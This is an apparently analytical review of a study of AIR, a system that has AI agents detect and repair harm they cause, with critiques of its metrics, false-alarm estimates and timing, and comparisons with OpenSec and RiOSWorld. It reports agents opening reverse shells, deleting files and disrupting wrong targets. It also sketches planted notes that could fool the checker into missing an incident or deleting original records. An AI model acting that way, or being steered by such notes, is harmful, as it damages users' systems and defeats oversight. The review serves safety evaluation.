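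The same category has 25 eradications but only 19 detections. AIR writes a guardrail after it detects an incident, so at least six of these eradications have no detected incident of their own. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, but a guardrail from one task may have prevented the same flaw in others. That would be useful, though the eradication count would then measure how well the category's guardrails covered its tasks rather than how often AIR learned from an incident.

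### What the code results leave out

Xiao and colleagues scored repair in only seven of the 25 code categories. AIR repaired all 122 incidents in those seven, including untrusted software installations, risky text written into files and interference with running processes.

The researchers attribute the gaps in the other 18 categories to irreversible harm. That explanation fits a sensitive file that the agent has posted online. But the 18 also include a badly chosen random seed and a list with duplicate keys, which a programmer would fix by editing the code. A test could have scored whether the agent made that edit. Of the 567 code incidents, 445 (78%) have no repair result.

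The incidents are also unevenly spread across categories. In each of five categories, all involving program flaws, the agent caused 30 incidents from 30 tasks. It caused eight by deleting sensitive files, five by opening a reverse shell (a connection that lets an outsider control the machine) and two by adding a risky alias to a shell start-up file. Guo and colleagues had found that agents refuse dangerous operations on the operating system more often than buggy code. AIR detected every reverse shell, but five cases are little evidence that it can be trusted with such a serious attack.

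The evidence for computer-use agents is thin. AIR detected 44 of 47 incidents, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 83% to 98% for the true detection rate. The agent caused harm in only 22% of its risky tasks. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the tasks and the agent's limited skill with web pages. In *RiOSWorld*, most of the ten agents carried out the risky goal in more than 45% of tasks and showed an intention to do so in more than 75%. The task selection and scoring differ, so the rates can't be compared exactly, but a more capable browsing agent would probably cause more incidents, and more complicated ones, for AIR to handle.

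In these tests, Xiao and colleagues compared AIR with versions of itself that lacked repair instructions or new guardrails, but not with any other system. An easy comparison would have been to ask GPT-5 after every step whether the agent had just caused any harm. If GPT-5 had recognised nearly as many incidents that way, writing 80 rules would have added little to detection.

### Who decides that a repair worked

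RedCode checks the outcome of each test case with a script. If the task was to delete `/etc/passwd`, the script lists the files in `/etc` inside the container (the isolated environment where the agent worked). If the task was to stop a process, it lists the processes still running. If the task was to read a file, it searches the output for a word from that file. Guo and colleagues wrote these scripts because language model judges make mistakes and a trajectory may lack the evidence needed to judge the outcome.

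Xiao and colleagues decided by hand whether an incident had occurred and whether the response was reasonable. They do not report how often independent raters agreed. Some human judgement was unavoidable, because a script can easily confirm that a copied file is gone, but writing one to confirm that the agent damaged nothing else while removing it would take much more work.

People can disagree a lot about which repair is better. For *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, annotators read about an incident and chose the better of two recovery plans. Two people independently judged 130 of the pairs, and their agreement was only slightly better than chance (a kappa of 0.15). The researchers interpret this as a difference in priorities, with some people wanting the quickest fix and others wanting to be consulted first. AIR's labels are probably more consistent, because choosing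 between two plausible plans is harder than judging whether coffee is still on the floor, but a second rater would make them easier to trust.

A yes-or-no count also gives a good repair the same score as a barely acceptable one. The annotators judged plans on eight qualities, including speed, thoroughness, whether the plan caused new harm, and how well it kept people informed. They tended to choose fast, closely targeted plans over plans that were thorough or prevented a recurrence. In one test from the same paper, an agent mistakenly posts a spreadsheet of employee data in a public chat channel. It then deletes the message, checks that only the accounting team can open the file, posts it in the right channel and tells the people concerned what happened. AIR could get credit for repairing this incident after the second step, even though it abandons the original task and so would not send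 the accountants their spreadsheet.

The researchers also used these preferences to choose repairs. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote ten recovery plans, and a small model trained on 1,130 human comparisons picked one. After people watched complete recoveries on 50 test tasks, the researchers estimated that they would prefer this system's work to the ordinary agent's 67% of the time. Such a comparison shows which repair is better but not whether either made the computer safe. A test could use scripts to check the final state and people to rate how the agent got there.

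### Seconds to detect and repair

| Average time in seconds | Code | Household | Computer-use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own execution | 10.2 | 20.8 | 74.3 |
| Check | 6.9 | 8.6 | 11.7 |
| Repair | 10.5 | 22.2 | 25.9 |
| Writing a guardrail | 49.3 | 94.0 | 36.3 |
| A safe task without AIR | No figure | 27.4 | 64.8 |
| A safe task with AIR | No figure | 39.6 | 90.6 |

After the harmful tool call ended, AIR took about 17 seconds on average to detect and repair an incident for the code agent, 31 for the household agent and 38 for the computer-use agent. Xiao and colleagues rightly advise against comparing these times with the days or months that companies often take to find and contain a security breach. They start timing when a rule's trigger fires, a moment after one known step, while a company has to discover the breach first.

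The figures don't show how quickly AIR stops the harm, because the repair time covers both containment and recovery. After the household agent pours coffee on the television, a typical check takes about nine seconds, and the agent could switch off the power at any point in the 22 seconds after that. For an electrical hazard, it matters whether the power goes off early or late in that period. The repair times also leave out incidents that AIR missed, since it never began to repair them.

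AIR also slows down safe tasks. Household tasks took 1.44 times as long with it, an extra 12 seconds, and browser tasks took 1.40 times as long, an extra 26 seconds. These delays may be acceptable for unattended work, but someone waiting for the result would notice them.

Checking rules could take much longer for a code agent. It has one tool for running programs, so all 25 of its rules would have to share a trigger. If a developer loaded all of them, every program the agent ran would raise 25 questions. At the average speed in the table, answering them one at a time would take nearly three minutes. The harness could ask them in parallel or combine them in one prompt, though a combined prompt might produce less careful answers. The missing figure for safe code tasks would have helped to show how long the delay is in practice.

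### No false alarms in 85 safe tasks

AIR raised no false alarms in the 50 household tasks or the 35 browser tasks. The result is encouraging, but these are small samples. If every safe task has the same chance *p* of a false alarm, the chance of seeing none in *n* tasks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves reasonably plausible:

- for 50 tasks, *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/50), or about 6%
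- for 35 tasks, *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/35), or about 8%

Because incidents are rare in everyday use, even a 5% false alarm rate would be a serious problem. If one task in 100 caused an incident, AIR would interrupt about five harmless tasks for every real incident.

The tests may also have given AIR few chances to make mistakes. The extra time on a safe household task equals about one and a half checks at the average speed, and the extra time on a browser task equals just over two. If checks on safe tasks take about as long as checks on incidents, the 85 tasks included only around 150 checks in total. The agent also failed 27 of the 35 browser tasks for reasons unrelated to AIR. A failed task can still trigger checks, but an agent that gets stuck early never reaches the later steps, where it might do something that looks suspicious.

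The most informative safe tasks closely resemble incidents. The AIR paper describes one in which the agent fills a mug with water, finds a plant and pours. Pouring triggers the rule about liquid on electrical appliances, and AIR has to distinguish the plant from an appliance. A larger test could use many pairs of safe tasks and similar incidents, such as coffee poured into a cup beside a television rather than onto it, or a genuine security notice from the user's bank alongside a phishing email.

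Xiao and colleagues didn't report false alarms for the code agent, where they may be most likely. Ordinary programming involves installing packages, deleting temporary files and stopping processes, each of which resembles one of the 25 kinds of risk. The researchers also didn't measure how many safe plans the new guardrails blocked.

### Rules written by GPT-5

Writing rules by hand takes time, so Xiao and colleagues also tried having GPT-5 write them. They gave it a description of each agent and its tools, three hand-written rules as examples, and sample risky tasks from the test sets. GPT-5 wrote 25 rules for the code agent, 20 for the household agent and 25 for the computer-use agent, and nobody corrected them.

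The agents attempted the risky tasks again under these rules. The code agent caused 557 incidents, the household agent 149 and the computer-use agent 44. The published success rates don't all use the same denominator. For example, the household repair rate of 88.8% matches 127 of the 143 incidents that AIR detected, while the code eradication rate of 91.0% matches 507 of all 557 incidents. The table gives every rate recalculated as a share of all incidents.

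| | Hand-written rules | Rules written by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Code: detected | 95.6% | 84.6% |
| Code: eradicated | 94.4% | 91.0% |
| Household: detected | 100% | 96.0% |
| Household: repaired | 93.7% | 85.2% |
| Household: eradicated | 96.5% | 86.6% |
| Computer-use: detected | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Computer-use: repaired | 91.5% | 75.0% |
| Computer-use: eradicated | 91.5% | 79.5% |

Xiao and colleagues conclude that model-written rules can approach the effectiveness of hand-written ones. They do for household detection. For computer-use repair, the published rate of 84.6% excludes the incidents that AIR missed, and a quarter of all incidents went unrepaired when these are included. Chance could explain part of the gap between model-written and hand-written rules, since each set was tested on fewer than 50 incidents. The code results again include more eradications than detections, this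 time by 36.

Some of GPT-5's rules followed the examples too closely. One check looked for a metal fork in a microwave and would have missed a metal spoon. Others were too vague, such as "microwave may cause a fire hazard", which doesn't specify what the agent has to have done and could flag someone heating soup. Xiao and colleagues say that vague rules increase false alarms, but they give no false alarm rate for the model-written set. They recommend having a person review and correct such rules before use. This seems like little work, since a developer could read all 70 in an afternoon and both faults are easy to spot.

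GPT-5 also had help that it wouldn't have in practice. The test covered the full task sets, including the tasks GPT-5 had seen as examples. More importantly, the examples showed it what kinds of harm to expect. A company deploying a new agent would have to list those harms itself.

### Adding an adversary and more models

A stronger test would include someone trying to make the response fail. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) describes such a test for agents that defend a company's network. These agents respond to an outsider's attack, so the results don't apply directly to an agent repairing its own mistakes, but much of the test's design does.

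In each simulated incident, an attacker sends a phishing email, uses the stolen password, moves to another machine, reaches the company's data and tries to send it out. A language model plays the attacker and chooses among permitted moves. The attack continues while the defending agent reads logs, alerts and emails, some of which contain planted instructions. The agent has 15 steps in which it can isolate a machine, block a web domain or reset a user's account. Barnes scores containment by the agent's actions, not by the claims in its report.

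Four models each faced 40 incidents.

| Model | Took any containment action | Acted against at least one wrong target | Average step of first containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 8.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 10.6 |

The models identified the real threat whenever they acted, but they also shut down unrelated things. A test that measured only whether the agent had found and contained the incident would have given GPT-5.2 an excellent score, even though it also disrupted something unrelated in most incidents. AIR's results don't separately count this kind of damage.

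Barnes considers Claude Sonnet 4.5 better calibrated than GPT-5.2 because it investigated for longer and hit fewer wrong targets. But much of the difference in wrong targets comes from Claude acting less often. It contained nothing in 15 of the 40 incidents, and when it did act, it hit a wrong target 72% of the time, compared with 82.5% for GPT-5.2. Barnes acknowledges that the scoring has no penalty for failing to contain an attack. A fair test of a response system has to count both unnecessary actions and missed incidents, because otherwise a system can improve its score by doing less.

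The spread between the models is also a reason to test AIR with models besides GPT-5. AIR's evaluation used GPT-5 for every job, so the results can't show which job depends most on the model's ability. Researchers could run the agent on one model and the checks on another, then swap them. They could also use this test to measure how much an agent's leniency towards its own actions affects detection.

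Planted instructions that fitted the scenario made Barnes's agents act on false information in 15% to 25% of incidents, while crude ones rarely worked. An attacker could use the same method against AIR by leaving a note that labels a copied customer list as dummy data, so that the check finds no incident. A note could also label a folder of original records as a leaked copy, so that the agent deletes it as a repair. RiOSWorld's phishing pages don't test either attack, because they are designed to make the agent misbehave, not to mislead the system that checks it afterwards.

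### New tasks and new kinds of harm

Since Xiao and colleagues wrote their rules from the test sets' descriptions, a better test would withhold some of the material from whoever writes the rules. It could do this at two levels.

Developers could also test rules on held-out tasks, where they know the kind of harm but not the particular cases. For each kind of risky code in RedCode, a developer could write a rule after reading 10 tasks and test it on the other 20. This would show, for example, whether a rule about copied files also works for files the developer hadn't thought of. The test would be more demanding if some of the held-out tasks came from elsewhere, because RedCode's tasks within a category are mostly variations on a single hand-written example.

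To test AIR on incident types for which nobody has written a rule, researchers could leave out five of the 25 kinds of risk when writing the rules and then let the agent cause them. AIR would probably miss most of these incidents unless a rule for a similar risk happened to cover them. The resulting detection rate would give an operator a better idea of how AIR handles new kinds of incident than the 95.6% rate on known categories does. In SecRespond, where Wang and colleagues gave the models no rules describing the attacks, every response was incomplete.

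Larger household tests exist. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, describes 45 adversarial scenarios with 1,350 hazardous tasks, covering danger to people, the surroundings and the agent. The tests score perception, planning and execution separately, and they show that many agents notice a hazard but don't plan or act accordingly. Separate scores would also be useful for AIR, because a repair can fail when the agent doesn't see the whole spill, chooses the wrong way to clean it up, or drops the cloth, and each of these needs a different improvement.

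### Measuring what the response saved

When harm can't be reversed, a test can still measure how much of it the response prevented. Suppose an agent is permanently deleting 1,000 customer files in small batches. A system that stops it after 20 files has done far better than one that stops it after 900, but AIR's evaluation would mark repair as inapplicable in both cases. For a file posted online, the score could depend on how long the file was public, whether the agent took it down, and whether anyone told the people whose data it contained. Adding these cases to the ordinary repair rate would make that rate hard to interpret, so they need a separate score.

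Tests need to measure recovery in elapsed time. *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (2026) instead compares its agent with three others by counting steps. Each action counts as one unit, an unnecessary action counts as two, and a response that never reaches recovery counts as 20. The agent recovers in fewer units than the other three, but it takes an average of 20 minutes to plan five actions, during which an attacker or a runaway script could carry on.

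Tests of AIR should measure how long harm goes uncontained, from when the environment first records it until it stops spreading, and should time recovery separately. If AIR misses an incident, the test should count the rest of the run as uncontained time. Otherwise, a system could improve its average by missing the incidents that take longest to contain.
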